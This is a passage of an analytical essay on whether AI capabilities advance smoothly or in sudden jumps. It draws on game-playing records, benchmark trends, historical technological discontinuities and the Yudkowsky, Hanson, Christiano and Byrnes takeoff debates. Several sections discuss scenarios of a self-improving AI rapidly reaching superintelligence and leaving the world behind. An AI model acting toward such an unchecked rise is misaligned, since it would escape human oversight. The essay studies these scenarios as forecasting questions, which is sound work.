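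Chess has a much longer record. The Swedish Chess Computer Association rates programs by playing them against one another on standard hardware. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI* found no jump in the association's top rating between 1984 and 2018 equal to ten or more years of progress at the previous rate. According to Grace's *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* (2013), the long-run gain was about 50 Elo points a year, and better hardware probably accounted for around half of it.

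The most notable jump in the chess record came in 2008 and equaled about four years of progress at the usual rate. The association had moved some programs to a faster computer just as a strong new program, Rybka 3, came out. The average program on the list gained 120 points then, more than two years of usual progress, so the faster computer probably caused a good part of the jump.

However, the chess list is a poor test of whether new methods cause jumps. For nearly the whole period, the top programs combined search with hand-written rules for judging positions. Deep Blue ran on special hardware and was never on the list. AI Impacts had also not investigated whether AlphaZero, DeepMind's self-taught program for several board games, was a discontinuity.

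Go is a better test because AlphaGo added trained neural networks to a field that had relied mainly on search. Grace found that Go programs had improved by about one stone a year for three decades. A stone is a free extra move for the weaker player, so the number of stones measures the gap between two players. In DeepMind's 2016 paper, AlphaGo running on a single machine gave Crazy Stone, one of the best earlier programs, four stones and still won 77% of their games, which put it more than four years ahead at the earlier rate of progress.

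In *AlphaGo and AI Progress*, Brundage (2016) also thought AlphaGo might be a few years ahead of schedule but attributed much of its lead to hardware. The largest version used 1,920 ordinary processors and 280 GPUs, far more than any earlier Go program. Adding hardware alone raised AlphaGo's rating from about 2,200, an amateur level, to well over 3,000, a professional one. With a single GPU, it would have been only slightly stronger than its best rivals.

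Experts disagreed about how surprising AlphaGo was. Rémi Coulom, who wrote Crazy Stone, had expected a victory like AlphaGo's to take another decade. But in 2011 Hiroshi Yamashita had extended the existing trend and predicted superhuman Go within four years, a forecast that Brundage considered off by only a year. *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* (Grace, 2020) dates superhuman play to 2017, after programs had spent more than 30 years improving from beginner level.

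Progress in Go then became much faster. AlphaGo Zero's 2017 rating was about 2,000 points above that of the version that beat Fan Hui in 2015. DeepMind treated 230 points as roughly one amateur rank, or about one stone, so Go programs gained in two years what would have taken nearly nine at the old rate. Ratings from games between related programs can exaggerate such gains, and Go is not among AI Impacts' 21 case studies. Still, these rough figures suggest that the faster progress after AlphaGo mattered at least as much as the first jump.

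### Emergent abilities

A score can also jump when the method stays the same and the model gets bigger. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Jason Wei and colleagues (2022) called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so that nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller models' results. In arithmetic, one of their examples, versions of GPT-3 scored close to zero until they reached about 13 billion parameters, when accuracy rose sharply.

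Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues (2023) argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that many of these leaps come from the way researchers score the answers. Suppose a task has ten steps, a model has to get all of them right, and each step succeeds or fails independently. Suppose also that every tenfold increase in training compute halves the error rate per step:

| Training compute | Accuracy per step | Success on the whole task |
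| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.6% |
| 10 | 0.80 | 11% |
| 100 | 0.90 | 35% |
| 1,000 | 0.95 | 60% |
| 10,000 | 0.975 | 78% |

Raising accuracy per step from 0.80 to 0.95 lifts success on the whole task from 11% to 60%. The smallest model gets 60% of steps right, but on a test of 50 such tasks it would score zero about three times out of four. Someone who saw only whole-task scores could easily conclude that it lacked the ability altogether.

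When Schaeffer and colleagues gave GPT-3 partial credit for nearly correct answers, its arithmetic scores improved smoothly with model size. When they used larger test sets, the small models scored above zero. They also found that more than 92% of the apparent emergent abilities in BIG-Bench, a large collection of language tasks, appeared under only two scoring rules, one of which gave credit only for an exact match.

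Their argument doesn't explain every case. Zhengxiao Du and colleagues reported in 2024 that performance on some tasks stayed at chance until a model's loss fell below a certain level, even with smoother scoring. The assumption that each step fails independently at a fixed rate can also be wrong. Liang and colleagues' model did much worse on long chains of operations than would be expected from its results on short ones.

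All-or-nothing scoring may also be the right choice. A sum with one wrong digit is wrong, and a program with one bad line may not run. For someone who needs the whole answer, usefulness really does jump, even if the underlying skill grew gradually. But such a jump is weak evidence of a new method, because scaling up an old one can produce it too.

### How developers train reasoning models

The biggest recent change in how companies train language models came with reasoning models. OpenAI released the first of them, o1-preview and o1-mini, in September 2024 but said little about their training. The Chinese company DeepSeek described its own method more fully in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025).

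Developers often start by showing the pre-trained model worked solutions so that it learns to set out its reasoning clearly. They then give it problems whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics questions with numerical answers or coding tasks with automatic tests. The model attempts each problem several times, and each attempt earns a reward of 1 if the final answer is right and 0 if it is wrong.

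Suppose two of eight attempts are right. The average reward is 0.25, so the right attempts are 0.75 above average and the wrong ones 0.25 below. The training procedure adjusts the weights to make every token in the right attempts slightly more likely and every token in the wrong ones slightly less likely. (DeepSeek also divides these differences by the spread of the rewards.) Nobody has to mark the individual steps. If checking its work helps the model reach right answers, it will check more often. If all eight attempts fail, every reward equals the average and the model learns nothing from that problem.

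DeepSeek trained one version, R1-Zero, without any worked solutions. Its score on the AIME, a difficult American mathematics competition, rose gradually from 15.6% to more than 70% over thousands of training steps, and its answers grew much longer. The public sees only the models that companies release, so a gradual gain during training can look sudden.

### Epoch's test for acceleration

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), published in April, tested whether progress had sped up on four measures:

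- The Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet set at 130 and GPT-5 at 150
- The time horizon of METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, which is the length of task a model completes half the time, judged by how long the task takes a skilled person
- An index of mathematical ability that Epoch built from several benchmarks
- An index based on WeirdML, a benchmark of unusual machine-learning problems that models solve by writing code

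Epoch used the logarithm of METR's time horizon, so a steady doubling would appear as a straight line. To build the mathematics index, it estimated an ability for each model and a difficulty for each question, using the logistic function:

probability of a right answer = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−a × (ability − difficulty)))

Here a measures how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. If a is 1, a model has a 5% chance of correctly answering a question 3 units above its level, a 50% chance for one at its level, and a 95% chance for one 3 units below. This puts models on one scale even if they took different tests.

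Epoch AI then fitted eight curves to each measure:

| Curve | What it assumes about progress |
| --- | --- |
| One straight line | The rate never changes |
| Separate lines for reasoning and other models | Reasoning models brought a jump, a new rate or both |
| A line with at most one bend | The rate may change once, at a date chosen from the data |
| A line with a logarithmic term | The rate keeps rising, but more and more slowly |
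| Quadratic | The rate rises by the same amount every year |
| Power law | The rate rises as a power of time |
| Exponential | The rate rises by the same percentage every year |
| Hyperbola | The rate becomes infinite at a finite date |

A more flexible curve can nearly always fit past data better, even when it predicts badly. Epoch therefore used cross-validation, which tests a curve on data not used to fit it. It fitted each curve to the early models only, predicted the scores of models released over the next six months and measured the errors. It then added one more model to the early group and repeated this. It also checked whether removing individual results changed which curve ranked first.

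More frequent releases can make progress look faster than it is. Epoch AI guarded against this by preparing the data in four ways. In one, it drew a straight line between successive records and gave every day equal weight. The main conclusions were the same in all four.

On three of the four measures, progress since 2023 had sped up rather than followed a single straight line. Across those three, fitting separate lines to reasoning models and other models gave the best predictions. Reasoning models brought a one-off jump, and their scores then rose two to three times as fast. Several steadily accelerating curves did almost as well on individual measures, so the data cannot rule out a rate that is still rising.

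WeirdML was the exception, as a single straight line predicted its data best. Epoch AI suggests this may be because the benchmark allows models only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, conditions that recent reinforcement learning has not focused on. But the WeirdML data start only about a year before reasoning models, so a change might not be visible even if there was one.

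The three measures on which progress sped up mostly test programming and mathematics. Companies have especially targeted these fields, which suit reinforcement learning. Progress may not have sped up as much on tasks that are harder to mark.

### A small jump and a much steeper slope

According to figures Epoch AI updated in September 2026, the top score on the capabilities index had risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models. It had risen by 6 points a year for the non-reasoning models from GPT-4 in March 2023 to GPT-4.5 in February 2025.

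On 12 September 2024, when o1-preview came out, the line for reasoning models was at 137.3 and the line for other models was at about 132.6. That gap of 4.7 points equals only about nine months of progress at the older rate. If the older line is extended to September 2026, the gap grows to about 20 points, or more than three years of progress, so most of the lead comes from the steeper slope of the reasoning-model line. Even three years is far short of the ten that AI Impacts requires for a substantial discontinuity.

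The comparison between DeepSeek's R1 and its ordinary language model V3 is unusually clean because DeepSeek built both from the same pre-trained model. V3 scored 133.1 on the index in December 2024, and R1 scored 139.7 less than a month later. That 6.6-point gain equals about a year of progress at the older rate. Google's first reasoning version of Gemini 2.0 Flash scored only about 1 point higher than the ordinary version, so the size of the gain depended heavily on how developers applied the method.

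The timing fits less well. An earlier analysis by Epoch AI dated the acceleration on the index to April 2024, five months before o1-preview. It estimated that progress sped up by 90% on the index, and by 40% in METR's time horizons from October 2024. If the data contain a jump, a fitted curve that can bend but not jump may place the bend too early, which could explain the April date. But Epoch AI warns that reasoning models arrived alongside heavier reinforcement learning and more computation per answer. The data cannot separate the effects of these changes.

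METR's original study in March 2025 found that the time horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. After METR revised its tests in January 2026, it put the doubling time since 2023 at a little over four months. At that rate, a one-hour horizon would grow to eight hours in just over a year.

The index has recently risen above its trend. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174 in November 2026, according to *The Epoch Brief* of 11 November, and Epoch reported six days later that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had roughly tied it. The trend Epoch AI published in September projected about 168 for that week, with a 90% prediction interval from 164 to 174. The new record is at the upper edge of that range and about five months ahead of the trend. It could be the start of another acceleration, but one or two models are not enough to tell, and the uncertainty range for a single leading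 model usually spans five or six points.

### Two leaps in 2026

Some measures changed far more abruptly. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of game-like environments in which a player must work out the rules and the goal without instructions. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched it in March 2026, people could solve every environment and the leading models scored under 1%. By November, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% on the standard setup, according to results quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026). His *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (2026) gives 79% for Claude Fable 5.2.

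GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% when testers used a setup adapted for OpenAI's models. The software around a model can therefore add almost 30 points without any change to the model, so it matters that the comparison with March uses the standard setup.

In *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (December 2026), the LessWrong writer djbinder ranked open problems in mathematics by how often papers mention them. Of the 100 most mentioned, 32 had been resolved in the previous six months, during a wave of AI results. That was more than had been resolved from 1992 to 2025, when the most in any single year was four.

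Mathematicians resolved at most 31 of these problems in those 34 years, or less than one a year. By AI Impacts' formula, the latest six months put the count at least 34 years ahead of its trend. But these results came from several systems over many months, not from a single advance, so they look more like a very large change in slope than a jump.

djbinder found no support for one possible explanation, that AI solved the problems that a lucky counterexample could settle. Among the 300 most discussed problems, counterexamples made up a fifth of the AI results, compared with a quarter of the human results over the previous decade.

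### Can smooth progress explain the leaps?

As in the ten-step example, steady growth in METR's time horizons can produce a leap in a score. Suppose a model is equally likely to fail in each hour of a task. If its horizon is one hour, it has a 50% chance of getting through each hour and completes a ten-hour task 0.1% of the time. If the horizon doubles at a constant rate, it reaches eight hours after three doublings, and the model then completes the same task 42% of the time. Real models' success rates fall somewhat more gently as tasks get longer, so actual leaps should be less steep.

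If this explains the leap on ARC-AGI-3, scores on similar tests should follow an S-shaped curve as general ability rises. We can check this on its predecessor, ARC-AGI-2, by comparing scores published by ARC Prize or the models' developers with Epoch AI's index values. The last model's index value is based on its approximate tie with Claude Fable 5.2.

| Model | Release | ARC-AGI-2 | Capabilities index |
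| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| o3 | April 2025 | 3% | 147.1 |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | 16% | 146.9 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | November 2025 | 31% | 153.1 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | December 2025 | 54% | 155.1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | February 2026 | 77% | 154.6 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November 2026 | 96% | about 174 |

Between o3 and GPT-5.2 Pro, the index rose by 8 points while the ARC-AGI-2 score rose from 3% to 54%. On a logistic curve, the leap from 1% to 70.3% on ARC-AGI-3 takes a gain in ability about one and a half times as large, or about 12 index points. The record on the index rose by about 15 points between March and November 2026, so general progress could account for the whole leap if ARC-AGI-3 responds to ability about as sharply as ARC-AGI-2 did.

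This is a rough calculation from two models, and other results in the table suggest not relying on it too much. Grok 4 and o3 have almost the same index value, but Grok 4 scored five times as high. Gemini 3.1 Pro did much better than GPT-5.2 Pro despite a slightly lower index value. Something more specific than general ability must also matter, perhaps training on similar puzzles. General progress was not entirely smooth over these months either, since the rise was 15 points and the trend predicted only about 10.

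The threshold explanation is harder to test for the open mathematics problems, because nobody can measure how hard a problem is before someone solves it, and a proof that is 90% complete doesn't add to the count of solved problems. Mathematicians probably couldn't easily solve any famous problem that is still open, so many of these problems may be only slightly too hard for people. If so, AI systems that improved steadily would solve none of them for years and then solve many in quick succession once they passed the best mathematicians.

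Higher spending could produce the same pattern. If one attempt at a proof has a 0.1% chance of success, ten independent attempts have about a 1% chance of at least one success, and 1,000 have about a 63% chance. A proof checker makes it practical to run that many because it can pick out the one that worked. OpenAI used about 10,000 agents on Navier–Stokes, so at least some of the increase in solved problems probably came from higher spending. To separate the effect of spending from that of better models, someone would have to give older and newer models the same problems, tools and budget.

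## Should a sudden leap be expected on the way to human-level AI?

AI's recent gains look more like changes in the rate of progress than sudden jumps, but the rest of the way to human-level AI may be different. Other technologies are a useful starting point for judging how likely a jump is, because many have much longer records. If large jumps are rare across technologies, anyone who expects one in AI needs a reason specific to AI.

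### How often have technologies jumped?

Grace (2020), in *Discontinuous progress in history*, reported what AI Impacts had found in 37 technological trends, ranging from the height of buildings to the price of books. Ten events each put some measure more than a century ahead of a clear earlier trend:

| Event | Date | Measure |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pyramid of Djoser | 2650 BC | Height of structures |
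| The steamship Great Eastern | 1858 | Size of ships |
| First transatlantic telegraph | 1858 | Speed of a short message across the Atlantic |
| Second transatlantic telegraph | 1866 | Speed of a short message across the Atlantic |
| Paris Gun | 1918 | Altitude reached by a man-made object |
| First non-stop transatlantic flight | 1919 | Speed of crossing the Atlantic |
| George Washington Bridge | 1931 | Longest bridge span |
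| First nuclear weapons | 1945 | Power of explosives for their weight |
| First intercontinental missile | 1957 | Speed of sending a weapon across the Atlantic |
| A new ceramic superconductor | 1987 | Highest temperature of superconduction |

Five more events were between ten and a hundred years ahead of a clear trend. Another 48 were at least ten years ahead of AI Impacts' best guess at the trend, but the earlier records were too short or too noisy for this to mean much.

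About a third of the trends (32%) had at least one jump of more than a century's progress. But many of the trends are long, and the average rate was only one such jump per thousand years. At that rate, a technology has about a 2% chance of a jump in the next 20 years. The chance is probably higher for a modern technology, since most of the jumps came after 1800, although better records may explain part of that. These jumps were rare, but they made up about 14% of all the progress in an average trend.

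Of the 15 trends that had a sharp change in their rate of progress, 14 had at least one such change that coincided with a jump. Grace had not checked this pattern carefully. If it holds, people who see a jump should expect fast progress in the following years too, as happened in Go after AlphaGo.

### Why explosives and Atlantic crossings jumped

Before 1945, explosives had taken about a thousand years to go from half to twice the power of TNT, weight for weight. One of the first atomic bombs was about 4,500 times as powerful as TNT. Nuclear weapons split atomic nuclei, which store far more energy than chemical explosives release by rearranging atoms.

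A nuclear chain reaction also has a threshold. Each atom that splits releases neutrons, which may split other atoms. If each split causes 0.9 more on average, 1,000 splits dwindle to less than one after 66 rounds, but at 1.1 they grow to over half a million. A bomb with slightly too little uranium or plutonium therefore barely explodes. Money also mattered, since the United States spent about $23 billion in 2018 dollars on the Manhattan Project, presumably far more than anyone had spent on explosives research before.

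The record speed for crossing the Atlantic jumped in 1919 without any new physics. Ships had held the record, and they had been getting gradually faster for about 80 years. Planes were improving more quickly, but none could fly the 1,600 miles or so without landing, so their speed didn't affect the record. If the Wright brothers' plane of 1903 had been able to cross the ocean at its top speed of about 30 miles an hour, it would have beaten the ships by only about six years of progress at their usual rate. By 1919, when John Alcock and Arthur Brown made the first non-stop flight across, planes had improved for another 16 years, and theirs averaged about four times the speed of the fastest liner.

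The same pattern appeared later with missiles. An unpowered projectile can cross the Atlantic only if it starts at about 7,000 knots, so the first missile with enough range had to break the speed record by a huge margin. Grace points out that anyone following the speed of rockets could have predicted this.

AI could jump if progress depends on a principle that nobody uses yet, or on parts that achieve nothing until all of them are in place. It could also improve steadily but be of little use for some purpose until it meets a requirement, such as being reliable enough to work without supervision. This second kind of jump should be easier to foresee.

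### How the choice of cases changes the answer

AI Impacts collected many of its cases by offering rewards for suggestions of possible jumps, so its 32% figure is at best an upper limit on how common jumps are in technology as a whole.

The forecaster Nuño Sempere tried to avoid this bias by taking 50 technologies from a Wikipedia list whose editors probably had no interest in jumps. Working mostly from the Wikipedia articles, he judged that 19 had jumped, 13 might have and 18 probably had not. He called 12 of the jumps big (24% of the list) and guessed that a third of those would meet AI Impacts' standard for a large, clear jump, so he put the share of technologies with such a jump at roughly 10%.

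Research by AI Impacts provides a partial check on that guess. A member of the group replied that it had studied eight of Sempere's technologies in detail, and that Sempere had rated seven of them as plausibly big jumps. The group had found large, clear jumps in three of those. Applying that ratio to his 12 big jumps gives about five technologies in 50, which is again 10%. But seven cases are very few, and his categories range in breadth from robotics to condoms. A broad field has more places for a jump to occur, and many of those jumps would hardly matter to the field as a whole.

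Sempere raised his estimate for AI to a 30% chance of a large, clear jump at some point. If a jump happens at all, he put the chance at about 2% a year. He said he had not derived these figures in a principled way.

Whether a trend shows a sudden jump depends as much on what is measured as on the technology. AI Impacts found an average of 4.6 jumps of any size in trends about a feature of a product, such as the size of a ship, compared with 0.7 in other trends. Features can jump because somebody sacrifices everything else for them. The Paris Gun fired shells 25 miles into the air, when the previous record was about one mile, but its shells were small and it was too inaccurate to hit a target smaller than a city. The Great Eastern weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship and never filled its holds. The first transatlantic telegraph was a huge advance for short messages, but it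 was so slow that messages longer than about 1,400 words would have arrived sooner by ship.

A leap on one AI benchmark may be like the Paris Gun's altitude record. Broader measures, such as how much research AI can do without help, are more relevant to whether the world will have warning, but they are harder to track.

One of Sempere's readers objected that almost any invention looks continuous to someone who digs through enough archives, and that it would be better to ask whether the invention surprised large groups and their leaders. Shipbuilding may have progressed smoothly in Europe, but it did not look that way to the Aztecs. The objection is fair, but it concerns who was paying attention more than how the technology developed.

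### Yudkowsky and Hanson in 2008

Eliezer Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson debated the rise of AI in 2008 on the blog Overcoming Bias. Yudkowsky thought intelligence depended on a few deep insights. He believed the first project to have them could build a program that improved itself, and that it might leave the rest of the world behind within weeks or even days. People later called this scenario "foom".

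Yudkowsky's main argument was about feedback. People improve computers without computers redesigning the human brain in return, but once an AI does AI research, each improvement also makes the researcher better. In a passage quoted in *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?*, he argued that such a loop should either die out quickly or explode, because anything in between would need an unlikely balance.

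Suppose a program finds a way to make itself 10% better, and each later round brings half the gain of the one before. The gains of 10%, 5%, 2.5% and so on add up to about 20%. If each round instead brings one and a half times the previous gain, the tenth round alone brings a gain of about 384%.

Yudkowsky also pointed to evolution. Humans and chimpanzees share about 95% of their DNA, yet only humans build rockets. He thought this "lightly suggests" a threshold at which one last addition makes a mind far more powerful.

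The best objection to the feedback argument is that it explains why progress would be fast after AI takes over research, but not why it would speed up suddenly. A sudden speed-up would require self-improvement to go from impossible to possible in one step. AI will probably help researchers a little, then a lot, before it replaces them. AI Impacts adds that feedback loops are common and very rarely run fast enough, for long enough, to dominate everything else.

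Evolution never selected chimpanzees for skill at technology, so their lack of it is weak evidence about what a brain of that size could do if someone designed it for technology. Human success may also owe less to individual intelligence than to language, which lets people share inventions. This reply works less well for differences between people. John von Neumann, one of the greatest mathematicians of the twentieth century, had a brain of roughly ordinary size.

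Hanson expected powerful AI to come from many small tools and a lot of accumulated content, meaning facts, skills and methods. If he was right, different groups would develop different parts, and no single team could easily get far ahead. There might never be a single day when somebody invents human-level AI.

The strongest reply to Hanson is that a general method may acquire the content by itself. AlphaGo Zero did this for Go, though Go was an unusually easy case. In 2017 Yudkowsky cited the rapid progress in Go as an example of fast gains without a self-improving program, and he no longer treated self-improvement as the only route to a rapid rise.

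### Christiano's argument for a weaker version first

According to Scott Alexander's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* (2022), the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano took over Hanson's side of the debate. "Takeoff" usually means the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. In *Takeoff speeds* (2018), Christiano argued that a slightly worse version of something is easier to build than the thing itself, so somebody will build the worse version first.

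In more detail, the argument for gradual progress runs as follows:

1. Powerful AI would be extremely valuable, so many groups will try to build it.
2. Most technologies combine many smaller inventions and work fairly well before all of them are ready. A team that can do something well after a year can usually do it slightly less well a little sooner.
3. Somebody will therefore build and use a weaker version of any very powerful system.
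4. When the stronger system arrives, it will replace the weaker one, so the step will be small.

The same reasoning applies to the worry that developers could copy a human-level program onto millions of computers overnight. AI Impacts compares this to a new audio player, which people can also copy at once, but which causes no great upheaval because every computer already has a slightly worse one.

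Christiano's forecast can be tested. He expects world output to double over a complete four-year period before it first doubles in a single year. The order matters because any year in which output doubles also lies within a four-year period in which it doubles. Doubling in four years means growth of about 19% a year, several times faster than the world economy has ever grown. The usual name for his view, "slow takeoff", is therefore misleading. He expects AI to change the world sooner than Yudkowsky does, because weaker AI would already have large effects. He gave a fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance.

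His argument for gradual progress is weakest where few people are working on a problem or where a half-finished version is useless. Guns fit the argument well because early ones were already better than crossbows in some ways, though worse in others, and gunmakers improved them over centuries. Powered flight is a poor fit, since few people were working on it when the Wright brothers made several advances within a few years. Nuclear weapons projects had enormous resources, but they had to cross a threshold before a bomb would work at all. AI no longer lacks investment, so the question is whether it has a similar threshold.

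Yudkowsky pressed this point in a 2021 exchange with Christiano. He also argued that bureaucracies move much more slowly than technology. Weaker AI might exist for years without doubling the economy, because laws, licences and cautious managers would keep people from using it.

Ordinary office work can have thresholds too. Suppose a person has to check every contract a model drafts because one in 100 contains a serious mistake. If the rate falls to one in 1,000, someone may still have to read every contract, and the cost hardly changes. But once mistakes are rare enough for a company to skip the check, most of the remaining labour disappears at once. Steady improvement produces a sudden effect, as with planes crossing the Atlantic. Different jobs will reach this point at different times, however, which should smooth the effect on the economy as a whole.

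### The olympiad forecasts

In 2021 Christiano and Yudkowsky looked for a disagreement that events would soon settle. This was difficult because they expected similar things in the near future. Yudkowsky listed several events that he thought were more likely on Christiano's view than on his own, including a four-year doubling of world output and a company spending $10 trillion to train one model. But Christiano also didn't expect a $10 trillion model until after the main dangers of AI had arrived.

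They settled on whether an AI could win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad in any year from 2022 to 2025. Christiano (2022), in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, gave this an 8% chance, and a 4% chance to an AI solving the hardest problem. Yudkowsky had said at least 16%. Christiano treated that as exactly 16% and worked out how much credit each of them would deserve:

- Credit to Yudkowsky if an AI won gold: log₂(16 ÷ 8) = 1 bit
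- Credit to Christiano if none did: log₂(92 ÷ 84) = 0.13 bits

One bit doubles the odds, so someone who had trusted the two men equally would now favour Yudkowsky by two to one. Christiano added in a comment that barely changing one's mind would also be reasonable, because neither of them had thought about the question very carefully.

Two AI systems reached the gold-medal standard at the International Math Olympiad in July 2025. The prediction market *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad by the end of 2025?* includes Christiano's clarification that the developers had to build the AI before the contest. The market resolved to "yes", and Christiano confirmed that he had lost.

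He had written in advance that a loss would raise his probability of a "hard takeoff", meaning a very fast one, from about 30% to 50%, and would suggest that he was too confident about the future in general. But he thought it would be little evidence about whether established trends continue, since there was hardly any trend in olympiad results to extend. He also thought it would not show that progress jumps in crowded fields, because few people had been working on automated proofs.

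AI systems reached the silver standard in 2024 and gold a year later. This supports part of Christiano's view, because a weaker version did come first. He had said silver would not surprise him, although he gave bronze or silver only about a 20% chance.

On the other hand, the winning systems were more general than the forecast required. Readers of the 2022 post had pointed out that an AI might win gold with special programs for geometry and inequalities if it was lucky with the choice of problems. OpenAI's system was a language model that wrote proofs in ordinary language without tools. OpenAI researcher Alexander Wei said the company had not used a "narrow, task-specific methodology" (quoted in Willison, 2025, *OpenAI's gold medal performance on the International Math Olympiad*).

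The result is good evidence that AI's mathematical ability grew faster than Christiano had expected, and Yudkowsky deserves some credit for being less surprised. But Yudkowsky also thought it perfectly possible that no AI would win gold by 2025. The forecast was about when AI would reach a certain level, so its outcome is weak evidence about whether progress comes in sudden leaps.

### Byrnes's case for a sudden rise

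Steven Byrnes, the AI safety researcher who divided up the sources of progress in language models, is one of the main current defenders of a sudden rise. Byrnes (2025), in *Foom & Doom 1*, expects it to come from a new method that works like the human brain. His argument has four main steps:

1. The cortex, the brain's outer layer, seems to use roughly the same learning method throughout. People with this one brain design have invented farming, computers and rockets. A fairly simple and very powerful method therefore exists, and nobody has worked out what it is.
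2. The method would need very little computing power. Byrnes guesses that a single graphics chip of the kind sold for video games could train and run a system that thinks as well and as fast as a person.
3. Language models became useful quickly by imitating human writing. A brain-like system would have to learn almost everything for itself, as AlphaZero did with board games. It would therefore look unimpressive until it had most of what it needed to overtake people.
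4. Its developers could then improve it easily by making it larger, running it faster and letting many copies share what they learned.

Byrnes estimates that once a system of this kind first looks relevant to human-level AI, reaching superintelligence might take between zero and 30 more person-years of research. Superintelligence here means AI that works things out far better and faster than people in nearly every field. For comparison, he cites an estimate of millions of person-years from *AI 2027*, a scenario based on continued progress in language models. He thinks the change would take at most two years and might even happen within a single training run.

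This kind of rise doesn't depend on self-improvement. Byrnes explains the difference with a rough formula that the philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed in 2014:

rate of improvement = effort and skill applied ÷ difficulty of improving the system

*AI 2027* predicts rapid progress because AI systems take over the research and hugely increase the effort going into it. Byrnes expects rapid progress because he thinks the research needed is not very difficult. Self-improvement might shorten the last stage of development, but by then the system would already be far more capable than people.

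Christiano can argue that developers will already have used size, speed and copying to make up for AI's other weaknesses, since all three are available before AI reaches human level. Byrnes replies that gradual progress would still require an obstacle, and he can't think of one that would let the new method do impressive things but keep it from superintelligence through hundreds of person-years of work.

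The history of language models partly supports Byrnes's prediction. In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, he argues that researchers quite quickly get close to the best results a method can give with their data and hardware. If so, a new method might not need decades of refinement. Gundlach and colleagues found only a small gain from refining the transformer, which fits this argument. But the transformer needed years of investment in computing power to have its full effect, so Byrnes's prediction depends heavily on his guess that the new method would need little of it.

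Ryan Greenblatt, another AI safety researcher, disputes this. In a comment on *Foom & Doom 1*, he argues that people will probably first get a new method to work inefficiently, using an enormous amount of compute. He expects someone with a large cluster of computers to automate much of AI research more than a year before anyone can train a superintelligence on a gaming chip. This is the same as Christiano's argument, with the inefficient version as the slightly worse one that comes first.

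Greenblatt gave about a 3% chance to the most extreme scenario, in which a small team with little computing power goes from an unimpressive system to superintelligence in under two weeks. He thought a milder jump, a sudden advance worth at least two years of AI progress, was more likely. He put the chance of one at about 10% before AI can fully automate AI research, and about 20% at any time before extremely powerful superintelligence.

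Other readers disputed the premises. One pointed out that a brain has about 100 trillion connections. Storing each as one byte would take 100 terabytes, thousands of times the memory of a gaming chip. Another noted that several alternatives to the transformer now perform about as well as it does, which might mean they share a limit and most gains come from scale. A third expected new kinds of memory and learning to work badly before they work well, which would give some warning.

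These objections are strong, but they don't rule out Byrnes's scenario. The memory calculation assumes that a program would need to copy every connection in the brain, and the similar performance of existing designs may mean only that nobody has found a much better one. Byrnes also points out that valuable ideas can be simple and still go unnoticed for a long time, as wheels on suitcases did. But his key estimates of 30 person-years and one gaming chip are guesses about a method that doesn't exist. His argument is a reason to take the scenario seriously, but it doesn't show that the scenario is the most likely one.

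### Which views have done best since 2020?

Christiano's view has best matched the general course of events. AI attracted enormous investment and large numbers of users long before it could do everything people can. Companies released a long series of models, each slightly better than the one it replaced, and several rivals have stayed close to one another in capability. This is hard to reconcile with a small project suddenly overtaking an unprepared world. Greenblatt treats the investment alone as roughly two-to-one evidence for a more gradual takeoff.

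In 2023, Christiano tried to estimate how strongly AI revenue favours a gradual takeoff over a fast one. He supposed that someone expecting a fast takeoff might put yearly revenue from general AI systems just beforehand anywhere from $10 million to $10 trillion, with each of the six factors of ten equally likely. He guessed that revenue would reach about $1 billion that year, which would rule out the lowest two. This had a two-thirds chance under the fast view and was almost certain under the gradual view, so it would favour the gradual view by 3 to 2. Revenue of $100 billion would favour the gradual view by 3 to 1.

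Byrnes rejected the calculation because his theory makes no prediction about revenue from language models. He compared it to blaming the law of conservation of energy for not predicting how fast tritium decays. Christiano answered that anyone who expects a sudden change must also expect that earlier systems will not already have transformed the world. Both points are reasonable, because revenue is evidence against a sudden rise from today's methods but much weaker evidence about a method that has not yet appeared.

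Yudkowsky has done better at predicting how quickly technical ability would grow and how far it might run ahead of the economy. In 2026 AI systems solved some of the most famous problems in mathematics, yet world output is still nowhere near doubling in four years. That fits his expectation that institutions would be slow to use what the technology could do. These results don't refute Christiano's prediction that output will double over four years before it doubles in one, because neither doubling has happened yet.

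Hanson correctly predicted that a large industry would develop AI and that AI would need a vast stock of human knowledge, but he expected too much to depend on separate tools. A single language model now does work that would once have needed thousands of specialised programs.

Byrnes's record on language models is poor so far. In 2025 he expected them to remain productivity aids, like search engines and programming tools, and never to become autonomous researchers. But the Claude model behind the 3-SAT result worked out the main idea on its own. An AI system might therefore discover the next method. Byrnes thought this unlikely, but he also doubted that it would change what happens afterwards.

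His central claim is about what happens after someone finds a brain-like method, and it is untested because nobody has found one. Yudkowsky's feedback argument is about what happens when AI no longer depends on people for the research itself. It is also largely untested, because although AI now does a growing share of AI research, people still choose most of the goals and supply the computers.

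## Does human-level AI need a method that has not been invented?

Several other researchers share Steven Byrnes's view that today's methods lack something, but they disagree about what is missing. They include Yann LeCun, Richard Sutton, Gary Marcus, François Chollet (who devised the ARC-AGI tests) and Ilya Sutskever (who co-created AlexNet and was later OpenAI's chief scientist).

| Researcher | What he thinks is missing | What he is working on |
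| --- | --- | --- |
| LeCun | Models that predict the physical world | "World models", at his company AMI Labs |
| Sutton | Continual learning from experience | OaK, a design for a reinforcement-learning agent |
| Marcus | Explicit symbols and reliable abstraction | Mainly arguing for hybrid systems |
| Chollet | Efficient learning of new tasks | Program search guided by neural networks, at his company Ndea |
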